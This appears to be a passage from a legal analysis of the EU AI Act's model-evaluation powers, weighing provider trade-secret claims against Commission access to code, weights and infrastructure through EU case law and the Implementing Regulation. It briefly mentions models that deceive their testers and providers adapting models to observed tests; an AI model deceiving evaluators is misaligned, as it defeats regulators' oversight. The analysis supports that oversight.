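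The conditions in Article 74(13) are not a secrecy exception, because they apply to any source code, secret or not. Once the authority has met them, the provider must give access however valuable the code is. If a court decided that the same conditions apply under Article 92(3), a provider could insist that the Commission try less intrusive methods first, but it still could not refuse access on the ground that the code is a trade secret.

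The history of Article 74 supports this reading. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that critics of the draft Act, including Microsoft and Google, thought access to source code and datasets might undermine intellectual property. The legislators kept the access powers but added a reminder, in Article 74(14), that authorities must treat what they obtain as confidential under Article 78. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou doubt that this reminder has any legal effect of its own, since Article 78 binds those authorities anyway, and suggest that it may have been meant to dispel the critics' concerns. If so, the legislators responded to those concerns by emphasizing the authorities' duty of confidentiality, without giving companies a right to withhold information.

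### How much the silence proves

There are strong reasons to expect that the legislators would have stated a secrecy exception to model access if they had intended one. They mentioned trade secrets repeatedly in the Act, including three times in the articles on model providers' duties. They also named source code in the sentence that creates the power of access, so they can hardly have overlooked that the material would be sensitive.

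Article 53(1)(d) is an exception to this pattern. It requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but has no reservation for trade secrets. Only the related recital, 107, mentions them, as something to take into account in deciding how technical the summary should be. So secrecy can be relevant to an article that has no reservation for it, and may still affect how the Commission should use its power under Article 92. But the example does not support refusing an evaluation outright, because providers still have to publish the summary.

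Article 92(5) obliges the provider to give access, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't, so the Commission doesn't need to argue from the Act's silence. The provider needs an exception to this clear duty, and EU courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly.

### Gauci's argument that secrecy obstructs regulators

Some lawyers think the Act protects secrecy much more than this. Gauci, the managing partner of a Maltese law firm, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), a post on the Oxford Business Law Blog, that Article 78 lets companies obstruct regulators simply by asserting that something is secret. Gauci says regulators have to show that access is "strictly necessary", a standard that the Act does not define, while companies need little evidence to claim confidentiality. A regulator may therefore have to go to court before it can do its job, and meanwhile the company can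 redact or withhold documents.

He blames this on two omissions in the Act. It has no procedure for resolving disputes about secrecy or for compelling disclosure on confidential terms, and it does not distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator. He proposes, among other remedies, a presumption in favour of disclosure and a ban on categorical refusals.

This is a reasonable worry about enforcement, because a company with good lawyers can delay a regulator for a long time with an argument that it eventually loses. But Gauci thinks such a company ought to lose, so his post does not support a provider's refusal. He writes that such firms protect their secrets "not by legal merit but by design inertia", and he thinks that a 2025 judgment on credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, shows the law moving against them.

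His account of Article 78 also relies partly on words that are not in it. He quotes the article as requiring protection in accordance with Union and national law "on confidentiality" and adding that this protection "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". Neither phrase appears in the adopted text or in the current version that Osborne Clarke reproduces. The first phrase does not seem to come from an earlier draft either, since the equivalent article in the provisional agreement, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 70*, opens in almost the same words as the final Article 78.

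Because Article 78 lacks the second phrase, it is slightly less favourable to the Commission than Gauci supposed. The nearest equivalent is the reference to effective implementation in Article 78(1)(b), which is less direct. His summary also leaves out the word "obtained", a more important omission. Article 78 mainly governs how authorities must treat information they already have, but without that word it can look like a rule about which information they may acquire.

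Article 78 also gives no effect to a bare assertion of secrecy. The Court of Justice rejected "mere claims" of confidentiality in the Polish procurement case, and nothing in the AI Act reverses that for companies dealing with the Commission. Article 53 alone has separate rules for what a provider must disclose to regulators, to companies that build on its model, and to the public, so Gauci's complaint that the Act ignores the difference between public and confidential disclosure is hard to accept.

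Secrecy in the Act is a bigger problem for the public than for regulators. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who welcomed the power to inspect source code as a step towards real transparency but feared that the confidentiality rules would prevent civil society from seeing what regulators learn, leaving outsiders dependent on what companies chose to tell them. This is a fair criticism of rules that let the Commission see a secret while keeping it from the public, but a provider can't use it to justify withholding the secret from the Commission.

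Part of Gauci's case is also out of date. He wrote in July 2025, a year before the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, and mainly about high-risk systems and national authorities. He does not discuss Article 92. Access decisions must now be specific, and under the Regulation the provider may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Independent experts must commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols, which partly meets Gauci's call for cleared technical assessors. The Regulation does not create the secure facilities for examining algorithms that he also proposed.

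He is still right that there is no dedicated procedure for disputes over access. The Implementing Regulation has a fairly detailed procedure for disputes about secrecy, but it covers whether other people may see material the Commission already has, and it applies only once the Commission has opened proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission may then set a deadline for a document's owner to substantiate each confidentiality claim, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the owner fails to do so. If the Commission intends to disclose something the owner considers secret, the owner has a week to object. The Commission may respond with a reasoned decision, and must wait at least another week before disclosing it.

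A provider that thinks a component is too sensitive to show to the Commission itself has no equivalent procedure. It does have several chances to say so:

- It can raise the matter in a structured dialogue, if the AI Office chooses to hold one.
- It can make a reasoned request for more time, although the Commission may refuse.
- It can submit observations on the independent experts, but only about whether they meet the criteria for appointment.
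- It can rely on Article 94, which gives model providers the general procedural rights in EU product law. These include an opportunity to be heard before an authority takes a decision against a company, normally with at least ten working days to respond.

None of these obliges the Commission to rule separately on a secrecy claim before the access deadline. Gauci suggests giving companies 30 days to substantiate such a claim. If a company failed to justify its position adequately, the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure environment. A deadline would probably help both sides, since the provider would get an answer on each component and the Commission would know how long the argument could last. Without one, a provider has to raise its objection in any exchanges before the access decision or challenge the decision in court, and it has to comply in the meantime unless the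 court suspends the decision.

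## What EU courts have said when companies withheld secrets from regulators

Neither the Trade Secrets Directive nor the AI Act lets a provider keep a secret from the Commission, but EU courts have sometimes recognised unwritten exceptions. A provider could still defend its third premise, that a ban on obtaining secrets binds the Commission, if it found a precedent.

No EU court appears to have ruled on Article 92 so far. This is unsurprising, since the Commission has had the power only since August 2026, and such cases are slow. When the chipmaker Qualcomm challenged a Commission demand for information in June 2017, the General Court, which hears these challenges first, took until April 2019 to rule, and the Court of Justice took until January 2021 to decide the appeal. (A judge can rule much faster on a request to suspend a decision, so the first ruling on Article 92 may well be of that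 kind.)

The argument therefore has to rely on analogy, mainly with competition law. Under Regulation 17 of 1962, and Regulation 1/2003 which replaced it, the Commission may order a company to supply necessary information, may penalise a refusal, and must respect professional secrecy. The AI Act combines the same three elements. Companies have been challenging competition orders for more than forty years, so the courts have heard most of the objections a model provider might raise.

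### SEP and the gas contract

The closest case is the European Court of Justice's *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994). SEP was made up of the four Dutch public electricity generators. Its main gas supplier was Gasunie, which had a de facto monopoly in the Netherlands. The Dutch state owned half of Gasunie, and the Minister for Economic Affairs had to approve its fundamental decisions on sales. In June 1989 SEP signed its first contract with another supplier, the Norwegian company Statoil. SEP and Gasunie then agreed a "code of cooperation" to deal with any further such contracts, and the Commission began to investigate whether their arrangements broke competition law.

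The Commission asked for the code and the Statoil contract, but SEP sent only the code. In August 1990 the Commission ordered SEP to produce the contract within ten days, arguing that confidentiality could not justify a refusal because the Commission itself had to keep the contract secret. SEP replied that it was mainly worried about the Dutch state. Regulation 17 required the Commission to send copies of the most important documents to national authorities, and the Dutch ministry concerned also dealt with Gasunie, SEP's main supplier. Gasunie might therefore learn what terms its new rival, Statoil, had offered.

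The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) thought the law already dealt with this, because national officials could neither disclose the contract nor use it to set Gasunie's commercial policy. On appeal, the European Court of Justice disagreed. A duty not to disclose a document does not stop its readers from taking it into account, and the Court had accepted in an earlier case that authorities need not suffer "acute amnesia" about what they have lawfully seen. Nobody could effectively make officials forget Statoil's terms if they also had a say in Gasunie's prices.

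SEP nevertheless lost. The Court held that the Commission did not have to forward the contract automatically. If a company raises a relevant objection that a document contains business secrets a national authority should not see, the general principle protecting business secrets may limit the Commission's duty to pass the document on. If the Commission still wants to pass it on, it must first adopt a reasoned decision that the company can challenge in court. SEP could rely on its secrets in that challenge, but not as a ground for refusing to give the Commission the contract.

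The judgment gives a provider's opponents only limited support. Its official summary lists the possibility of relying on business secrets against an order to produce a document as "None", but the summary is not part of the ruling. SEP's main objection concerned the Dutch state, so the Court did not need to answer a company that distrusted the Commission itself. Still, the circumstances were about as favourable as a company could expect. The Court agreed that the contract was sensitive enough for disclosure to cause real damage and that the safeguard the lower court had relied on did not work. It restricted what the Commission could do with the contract but left SEP's duty to produce it in place.

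This reasoning applies well to the AI Act. Suppose a member state owned a large share of an AI company, and the AI Office proposed to send a rival provider's training methods to an authority in that state. *SEP* would give the provider a strong argument against sending them, or at least for a reasoned decision beforehand. The same worry arises if an outside expert also advises a competitor, because the expert would still know what they had learned, even after promising confidentiality. Neither concern would give the provider an argument for withholding the material from the AI Office's own staff.

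SEP asked the court to suspend the order while the case was pending, and the court refused. SEP appealed against the refusal, but withdrew its appeals once the Commission undertook not to show the contract to any national authority before the first judgment. A provider could reasonably ask for a similar undertaking about who will see its code.

### Akzo and the complaining competitor

The rule about reasoned decisions came from *Akzo Chemie*, a 1986 case about secrets disclosed to a competitor. Stuart summarises the facts in *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission*. The competitor, ECS, complained to the Commission about the chemicals group Akzo. The Commission obtained documents from Akzo's offices, and Akzo identified which were confidential. The Commission then gave some of the documents to ECS.

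The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to hand over the documents. It held that the Commission may never give a complainant documents containing business secrets, since a competitor could otherwise lodge a complaint just to read a company's files. The Commission decides whether a document contains such secrets, but it must hear the company first, give reasons, and leave enough time for the company to go to court before anyone else sees the document. The one-week waiting periods in the AI Act's Implementing Regulation are a version of this rule.

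Akzo's case concerned what the Commission did with the documents, and the Court did not suggest that the Commission was wrong to have them. The ruling still matters for model providers, because companies that build on a model can complain about the provider to the AI Office, and some of those companies will compete with the provider.

Protection against disclosure to other companies is not absolute either. In a later case brought by the chemicals company ICI, reproduced by Lexploria, the Court of First Instance held that the right to protect business secrets "must be balanced" against the rights of defence of a company that the Commission has accused. Other companies' secrets could affect the form in which ICI saw the evidence, but the Commission could not rely on them to withhold it altogether, without even a non-confidential version or a list of documents.

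### Dun & Bradstreet and the credit score

Those cases are all much older than the Trade Secrets Directive. The European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned an automated system and a trade secret as the Directive defines it. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

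The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK an explanation. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more. It lost in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. Oddly, the company had told CK that her credit standing was very good.

CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that she needed, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. According to Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as Advocate General (an adviser to the Court of Justice), the company would also have to supply a list of at least 25 comparable cases so that she could check this information. The Viennese court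 asked whether the company could show its secrets only to an authority or a court, which would check them on CK's behalf. He reports that the Viennese court saw a drawback, since CK herself might then be unable to verify the explanation.

The European Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because it would explain very little to her. If the company thought the information due to her contained trade secrets, it had to give the "allegedly protected information" to the supervisory authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a member state cannot fix the result of that weighing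 in advance.

The word "allegedly" is important because a company that could withhold a document from the authority by calling it secret would be the judge of its own claim, and the authority could not tell a valuable algorithm from an embarrassing mistake. CK's case illustrates this danger, because the company's account fitted the facts so badly. The European Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states the duty with no exception for especially valuable secrets.

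But *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was about an individual's right of access under data protection law. The authority's role was to settle a dispute between a company and a customer, and the Court did not decide how much an authority may demand for its own investigation. A provider might add that the Commission is not neutral under Article 92, because it is the one asking for access, and that a provider should therefore be able to submit its secrets to a court instead.

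This objection is weaker than it seems, because data protection authorities are not neutral in that sense either. The GDPR empowers them to investigate companies and obtain "all information necessary" for their tasks, yet the Court still accepted that they could see the secret. It would also be strange if a company had to show its formula to an authority over one customer's phone contract, but could withhold its model from the body that supervises it for risks to the whole public. The judgment therefore supports the Commission, but only indirectly.

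### Legal advice and self-incrimination

EU law lets companies withhold some information from the Commission, most notably correspondence with a lawyer. In *AM & S Europe Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1982), the European Court of Justice considered the case of a UK-based company that had refused to let inspectors read its legal correspondence. The Commission wanted to examine the documents in full to check whether they were confidential, but the company offered only descriptions and extracts.

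Regulation 17 had no exception for legal advice, but the Court read one into it. The exception protects a client's correspondence with an independent lawyer if the correspondence serves the client's rights of defence and the lawyer is entitled to practise in a member state. Lawyers employed by the company do not count as independent. These conditions could surprise staff at an American AI company, who may assume that every email to the legal department is protected.

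A company that claims this protection must give the Commission evidence that the conditions are met, but does not have to reveal the letters' contents. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can order the company to produce the letters and penalise a refusal, and the company can then go to court. In this case, the Court received the documents in a sealed envelope. It annulled the order for those from independent lawyers and upheld it for the others still in dispute.

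*AM & S* is the best precedent for a provider that wants the courts to create a secrecy exception, because it weakens the argument that the AI Act's silence rules one out. *Legal Professional Privilege*, an article on the case law, notes that a report drawn up for the European Parliament proposed that Regulation 17 protect both lawyer-client confidentiality and a right against self-incrimination. The regulation included neither, but the Court later recognised both, within limits. A provider could therefore argue that a court might do the same for trade secrets under Article 92.

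However, the reasons for protecting legal advice do not apply to trade secrets. The Court protected legal advice because the laws of all the member states did so in similar circumstances, and because people cannot defend themselves properly if they are afraid to consult a lawyer. No such common principle lets companies withhold trade secrets from their supervisors, and Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive supports the opposite view. An exception for trade secrets would also restrict the Commission much more. It can still read a gas contract without seeing a lawyer's letter about it, but if it could not examine the parts of a model that were trade secrets, there would often be little left to evaluate.

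The second, narrower ground for withholding is that the Commission may not compel answers that might involve admitting an infringement which it has to prove. The Court established this in 1989, when it ruled on questions that the Commission had put to Orkem, a company it suspected of price-fixing. One question, as the case digest *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)* records, asked for details of any step or "concerted measure" that companies had considered or taken to support price rises, which amounted to asking Orkem to admit that it had taken part. The European Court of Justice (1989) gave the same ruling on the same day in a case brought by the chemicals company Solvay.

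In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance confirmed that companies have no general right to stay silent. They must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if these help to prove a case against them. Under this approach, the Commission could ask a model provider how often its model had given usable instructions for a cyberattack in the company's own tests. It probably could not demand an answer to "Why did you fail to assess this risk properly?", because that question assumes an infringement. Handing over source code or weights is not an admission, so the rule in *Orkem* against forced admissions gives a provider no reason to withhold them, however damaging the evaluation results.

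Both protections rest on the rights of defence, and they should also apply under the AI Act because it too allows the Commission to impose fines. Neither depends on commercial value, so the Commission can demand details of a training method that was very expensive to develop, even though it may be unable to demand a routine letter from an outside lawyer.

### Challenging the request

Companies have had more success when they challenged how the Commission requested information. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the European Court of Justice annulled a demand for information from a German cement company. The questionnaire ran to 94 pages and covered a large number of transactions in twelve member states over ten years. But the Commission explained its suspicions only briefly and vaguely, mentioning restrictions on imports, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive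 practices" in markets for cement and related products.

The Court held that the Commission must state its purpose precisely enough for the company, and later a court, to judge whether the information is necessary. It does not have to reveal everything it knows or give a full legal analysis. The Commission had begun inspecting cement companies in 2008 but did not send this demand until 2011. According to Lexgo's *Court of Justice annulled Commission's requests for information in cement cartel case*, the Court took into account that the Commission by then had enough information to be more specific. Three other cement companies won on the same day, according to the European Court of Justice's press release *Judgments in Cases C-247/14 P HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016).

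Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) points out that the Court did not directly fault the Commission for making a burdensome request. It also notes that the Commission had already dropped the investigation for lack of conclusive evidence. The companies won almost five years after the demand, too late to make much difference to the investigation.

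An access decision under Article 92 must also give reasons, so a provider could use the same argument against a decision that demanded weights, source code and training records merely "to investigate systemic risks". A decision would be much harder to challenge if it named the risk, for instance that the model could help someone break into power grids, and explained why API tests would not be enough. The analogy is not exact, because an evaluation of systemic risk need not start from a suspected infringement. The Commission would presumably have to identify the risk instead.

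Companies have a harder time winning with the argument that the Commission does not need the material. Qualcomm tried this after the Commission accused it of selling chipsets below cost to drive out a competitor, Icera. The European Court of Justice's *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021) describes how the Commission asked for more data to improve its comparison of prices and costs, and threatened a penalty of €580,000 for each day of delay. Qualcomm said that answering required at least €3 million and thousands of hours of work by fifty employees and sixteen consultants, according to Legal Era's *Qualcomm loses suit against EU Antitrust Regulator's Data demand*.

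Qualcomm lost in both courts. The General Court found that the work was significant but not disproportionate to the needs of the investigation, and that it made no difference that Qualcomm had not organised its records systematically. The data's clear connection with the suspected infringement was enough to make it necessary. Having to arrange factual data in a document for the Commission's convenience did not make Qualcomm incriminate itself. On appeal, the Court of Justice repeated that the Commission itself judges whether it needs particular information, according to IPWatchdog's *Qualcomm Suffers Court Setback in EU Antitrust Case* (2021).

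The Commission cannot demand whatever it likes, because the courts can check whether a demand is really connected to its stated purpose. But they give the Commission considerable discretion in judging what will help. A provider that argues the Commission could have learned the same thing from the API is asking a court to second-guess a technical judgment. The provider would be at a disadvantage, though it might still succeed, particularly if the Commission gave no reasons for rejecting the API.

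### Meta's data room

Sometimes a court changes the form of access. In 2020, while investigating how Facebook (now Meta) used data, the Commission ordered the company to hand over all internal documents that matched certain search terms. Meta objected that the terms would catch many irrelevant documents, including private ones. The EU General Court's eventual judgment, *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), covered issues including necessity, privacy, proportionality and professional secrecy.

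In October 2020, the President of the General Court partly suspended the Commission's order. The suspension covered only documents that contained sensitive personal data and were unrelated to Meta's business, and it lasted only until the Commission set up a safer way to examine them. Meta would put those documents in a virtual data room, a secure online space. As few Commission investigators as possible would read them there, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present, before any document went into the case file. The Commission added this procedure to its order in December 2020, and the General Court dismissed Meta's challenge in May 2023. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice, which has the final say on points of law.

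This is the most useful competition case for a model provider because it shows that a court can quickly impose conditions without removing the duty to cooperate. An evaluation on the provider's own machines, with its engineers present, would follow the same approach. But the President was protecting individuals' privacy in documents that were probably irrelevant to the investigation. A provider's weights are commercial property and usually central to an evaluation, so a judge might be less sympathetic.

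### Why weights are different from documents

All these cases are about information that someone reads, such as a contract, a formula or a set of accounts. An official who reads the Statoil contract learns Statoil's prices but does not acquire any gas, whereas copying a model's weights gives someone more or less the product itself. A provider could therefore argue that the courts developed their rules for evidence about a business and have never ordered a company to hand over its main asset.

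The best argument against relying on the precedents is that they don't address theft by hackers, and it has some force. When the courts treat professional secrecy as an answer to a company's fears, they are thinking of officials who might disclose its secrets. A duty of secrecy does not stop a hacker from copying a file. The possible loss is also much larger than in *SEP*, where the worst outcome was a weaker position in gas negotiations.

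However, in one respect weights are easier to protect than documents. The Court's concern in *SEP* was that readers cannot unlearn what they have read, so even a perfectly secure reading room would not have solved the problem if the wrong officials were in it. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers. An evaluator can test the weights on a machine that the provider controls and leave without a copy. The harm comes from copying, and access does not always require it. (The evaluator would still learn something about how the model works, so confidentiality would remain important.)

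Source code is more like the Statoil contract. A skilled engineer who reads a new training method may remember the main idea for years, even without a copy. A provider should therefore worry more about an expert reader who may later work for a competitor than about where the file is stored.

The difference between documents and weights therefore seems to affect how and to whom a provider must give access, more than whether it must. The duty in the AI Act does not depend on what the material is worth, and in *SEP* and the Meta case the courts dealt with the risk of harm by restricting how the Commission could use or view the material. The distinction could decide a case in one situation, where the Commission insisted on copying the weights to a system that the provider could show was insecure and refused to test them anywhere else. A court might well annul that decision, but the Commission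 could then adopt a new one with safer conditions, and the provider would have to comply.

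## How much access the Commission may demand

A provider that has no right to refuse an evaluation can still object that a particular request goes too far. This objection is more likely to succeed than a claim of secrecy, because EU law limits how much of a model the Commission may ask to see. The limit depends partly on how sensitive the material is, but mostly on how much an evaluator can learn without it.

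### The forms of access in Article 2

Article 92(3) of the AI Act names only APIs and source code, and leaves the rest to "further appropriate technical means and tools". Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation fills in the gap. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power to evaluate took effect. Under Article 2, the Commission may ask for:

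- access through APIs;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define but which presumably means using the model through the company's own tools;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model".

The system state is roughly everything the software keeps track of while the model works on an answer, such as the conversation so far, hidden instructions and the results of web searches. A tester who can modify it can delete an instruction halfway through a task and see whether the model behaves differently.

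Access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees", and the regulation adds that it is not limited to them. This matters because companies differ. At a small start-up any engineer may be able to copy the weights, while at a more careful company perhaps nobody can do so alone. If employee access were the ceiling, the Commission could see less of a model simply because its provider had tighter internal controls. Without that ceiling, the Commission could ask for something no employee has, such as a tool that records the model's internal calculations during a simulated cyberattack. The provider would then have to build it. (Qualcomm had to reorganise its data for the Commission, but building new software is a bigger demand.)

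An access decision may set minimum requirements for performance, delay and volume. Without them, a provider could comply with an interface so slow that ten thousand tests would take months. The regulation forbids constraints that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and whether a constraint does so depends on the evaluation. Making evaluators leave their phones outside the room would hardly impede their work, but limiting them to 100 prompts a day would. A ban on retraining the model would impede an evaluation of how easily its safeguards can be removed, but not one of whether its provider has a copyright policy.

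The Commission may require the provider to disable logs that could record the Commission's access, but only to the extent needed for "the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process".

Article 2 lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand, but no provider has to grant all of them. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the provider's duty covers the elements of the model necessary to achieve those objectives.

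### What the consultation changed

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026, under the reference Ares(2026)2709234, and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes its main provisions. The draft already listed weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, and most industry comments were about that list.

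CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, called the access the Commission could demand "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". It wanted access to a model to be a last resort, after documents had proved insufficient, and preferably through APIs. It also wanted providers to keep their logs, since the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.

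BSA (2026), which represents business software companies and whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, went further. It asked the Commission to remove weights, source code and employee-level access from the list, and to let evaluators "inspect" the system state but not modify it. BSA argued that regulators cannot sensibly order companies to guard their weights and also to give others access to them. It cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND listing 38 ways to attack a company and steal its weights, and warned that governments with weaker security or hostile aims would demand the same access.

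The Future of Life Institute took the opposite side in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk supported access to weights and infrastructure because API tests can miss systemic risks. He also supported switching off logs, because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. He wanted the regulation to cover versions of the model from before its developer added safeguards, and argued that testing only the finished product can miss capabilities that the safeguards hide.

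A comparison of the two texts shows which objections were followed by a change:

| Issue | March draft | Objection | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to purpose | No express test | BSA and others wanted access limited to what is necessary and proportionate | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Employee-level access | Listed | BSA wanted it removed; CCIA Europe called it a dangerous precedent | Still listed, and expressly not a ceiling |
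| Weights | Listed | BSA wanted them removed | Still listed |
| System state | "Inspect and modify" | BSA wanted "inspect" only | Still "modify", but during interaction with the model |
| Logs | "Disable and remove" | BSA and CCIA Europe wanted providers to keep them | "Disable" only |
| Live data sent through APIs | Commission chooses the method | CCIA Europe wanted providers consulted | Commission may invite proposals first |

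The industry got some wording changed but no form of access removed. The link to purpose is probably the most useful change for a provider. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) had pointed out that the draft had "no explicit upper bound" and suggested a test of necessity and proportionality. Insurers and pension funds use these models, and the association strongly supported the aim of scrutinising them, so this was more than a complaint from the companies under supervision. But "appropriate" is a softer word than "necessary", and the Commission seems to have chosen it deliberately, since several respondents had suggested the stricter word.

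The strangest change concerns employee-level access. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft provision on the day the Commission published it, calling it an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". The objection was a good one, and the Commission addressed it in the final text, but did so by making employee access a minimum example instead of replacing it with a narrower test.

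Uuk wanted an explicit reference to model versions without safeguards but did not get one. The Commission can probably still request such versions where they are necessary for the evaluation, at least if they count as versions of the same model.

### BSA's reading of the Code of Practice

BSA's best argument from existing practice is that the EU's own Code of Practice does not require companies to give evaluators access to weights. The code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. BSA says Measure 3.5 lets companies instead offer an API, testing on their premises or secure hardware.

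The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a company choose among an API, "on-premise access (including transport)", hardware that the company provides, and publishing the weights for anyone to download. BSA's description is correct but leaves out the last option. The omission hardly matters because no company has to choose that option.

What BSA leaves out about the rest of the code matters more. Measure 3.5 is about monitoring a model after its release. It requires companies to give outside evaluators the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), where these are available, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. A separate part, Appendix 3, governs the full evaluations that a company must carry out before release, including those by outside evaluators.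 These evaluators should have "adequate access", which includes, as appropriate:

- **logits**, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment;
- **activations**, the values inside the model as it processes an input;
- **gradients**, which show how a small change to each weight would change the output.

An ordinary commercial API provides neither activations nor gradients. A company can compute them on its own machines and pass on the results, so the code still does not require it to hand over a copy of the weights, but it does call for giving evaluators information about the model's internals. Appendix 3.2 also tells companies to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, and lists fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) among the methods. BSA argues that access to weights goes beyond what a regulator needs, partly because it would allow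 fine-tuning.

The code could not limit Article 92 in any case. It describes what companies agree to do for evaluators they choose themselves, when the companies are not under suspicion. A regulator checking whether a company's own evaluation was adequate may need to see more than the company's evaluators did. A provider can still cite the code as evidence of what experts consider adequate, and the code supports giving evaluators deep access on the provider's own machines.

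### Can the Commission list what the Act does not name?

A provider might argue that the Commission gave itself new powers when it added weights, infrastructure and other items to the list of what it may access. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU law may give the Commission the power to implement it, but not to change or add to it. That requires either new legislation or a delegated act under Article 290, which the European Parliament and the Council can block.

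The leading case is *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014). The Parliament challenged a Commission decision on EURES, a network through which national employment services share job vacancies, because it thought the Commission had added to the legislation. The Court of Justice held that an implementing act may provide further detail if it complies with the law's essential general aims and is necessary or appropriate for implementing the law, but may not supplement or amend the law, even on non-essential points. The Parliament lost because the decision only gave more detail on how the network would work.

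Article 92(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to set out "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", and Article 92(3) leaves the means of access open. Listing examples of "further appropriate technical means" seems to count as providing further detail, but some items on the list are less safe than others.

Access to the weights is legally the safest of the additions, although companies object to it most. Article 92(3) gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a model consists mostly of its weights. It would be odd if the Commission could read the code around the model but not examine the model itself.

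Hosting infrastructure is less secure. BSA points out that Article 92(3) is about the model and not about the machines it runs on. An evaluator who needs those machines in order to test the model properly is using them as a means of access, which fits the wording. A general inspection of a data centre would not fit it. (Infrastructure that belongs to another company is a separate problem.)

BSA also argues that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model but not intervene in it, so the word "modify" goes too far. That would be right if an official changed the model that customers were using, but changing an isolated copy to see how it reacts is an ordinary method of testing. The final wording fits a power to test better than the draft did, because it ties the modification to an interaction with the model. Even so, the Commission would avoid a dispute by specifying a separate test copy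 in its decision.

The power to have logs switched off is the most doubtful item, because it is not a form of access. BSA says it "has no textual basis in Article 92". The Commission would have to defend it as one of the "conditions for the evaluations", which seems arguable where the log would reveal the tests.

If the Commission may not amend the Act to widen its powers, it may not narrow them either, which undermines several of the industry's own proposals. BSA wanted the regulation to drop source code, which the Act expressly mentions, and to make a structured dialogue compulsory, although the Act leaves it optional. CCIA Europe contrasted the draft with Article 92(3), but its quotation stops just before the words "including source code". It also asked for a fixed order in which APIs come first, but Article 92(3) sets no order.

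Even a successful challenge might achieve little. A court that found one item on the list unlawful would have no reason to strike out the others, and the Commission could still argue that Article 92(3) itself covered its request. A provider is better off arguing that the Commission does not need the access in the case at hand.

### Strictly necessary

The first sentence of Article 78(2) lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers under the Act. CCIA Europe relies on this sentence to argue that access to a model must be a last resort.

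The limit in Article 78(2) does not fit Article 92 neatly. It refers to AI systems, not models, and to requests for "data", which may not be the right word for letting someone run tests. The Commission could argue on those grounds that the limit does not apply to model evaluations. That argument would not be very strong, because the same sentence also covers the exercise of powers under the Act generally, and the Implementing Regulation applies Article 78(2) to the independent experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. It would be odd if the experts had to respect a limit that the Commission did not.

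If Article 78(2) applies, its "strictly necessary" test takes precedence over the softer word "appropriate" in the Implementing Regulation. It may also give a model provider a better argument than Qualcomm had, because competition law requires only that the information be "necessary", and "strictly" suggests that a court should look more closely. No court has decided whether it should, and judges may well prefer to treat the two tests alike.

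"Strictly necessary" does not require the Commission to try every other method first and fail. If it already has good reason to think an API test could not answer its question, it does not need to spend three months running one. CCIA Europe's "last resort" standard is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may often give the right result.

### Companies' fundamental rights

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights leads to much the same test. A provider could rely on three of its articles.

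Article 7 protects private life, the home and communications. EU courts extend some of this protection to business premises, but allow authorities to interfere with them more than with homes. The article seems most relevant to hosting infrastructure, where an evaluator might come across users' conversations. As with the private documents in the Meta case, the sensible remedy is to keep that material out of the evaluators' reach and let the evaluation proceed.

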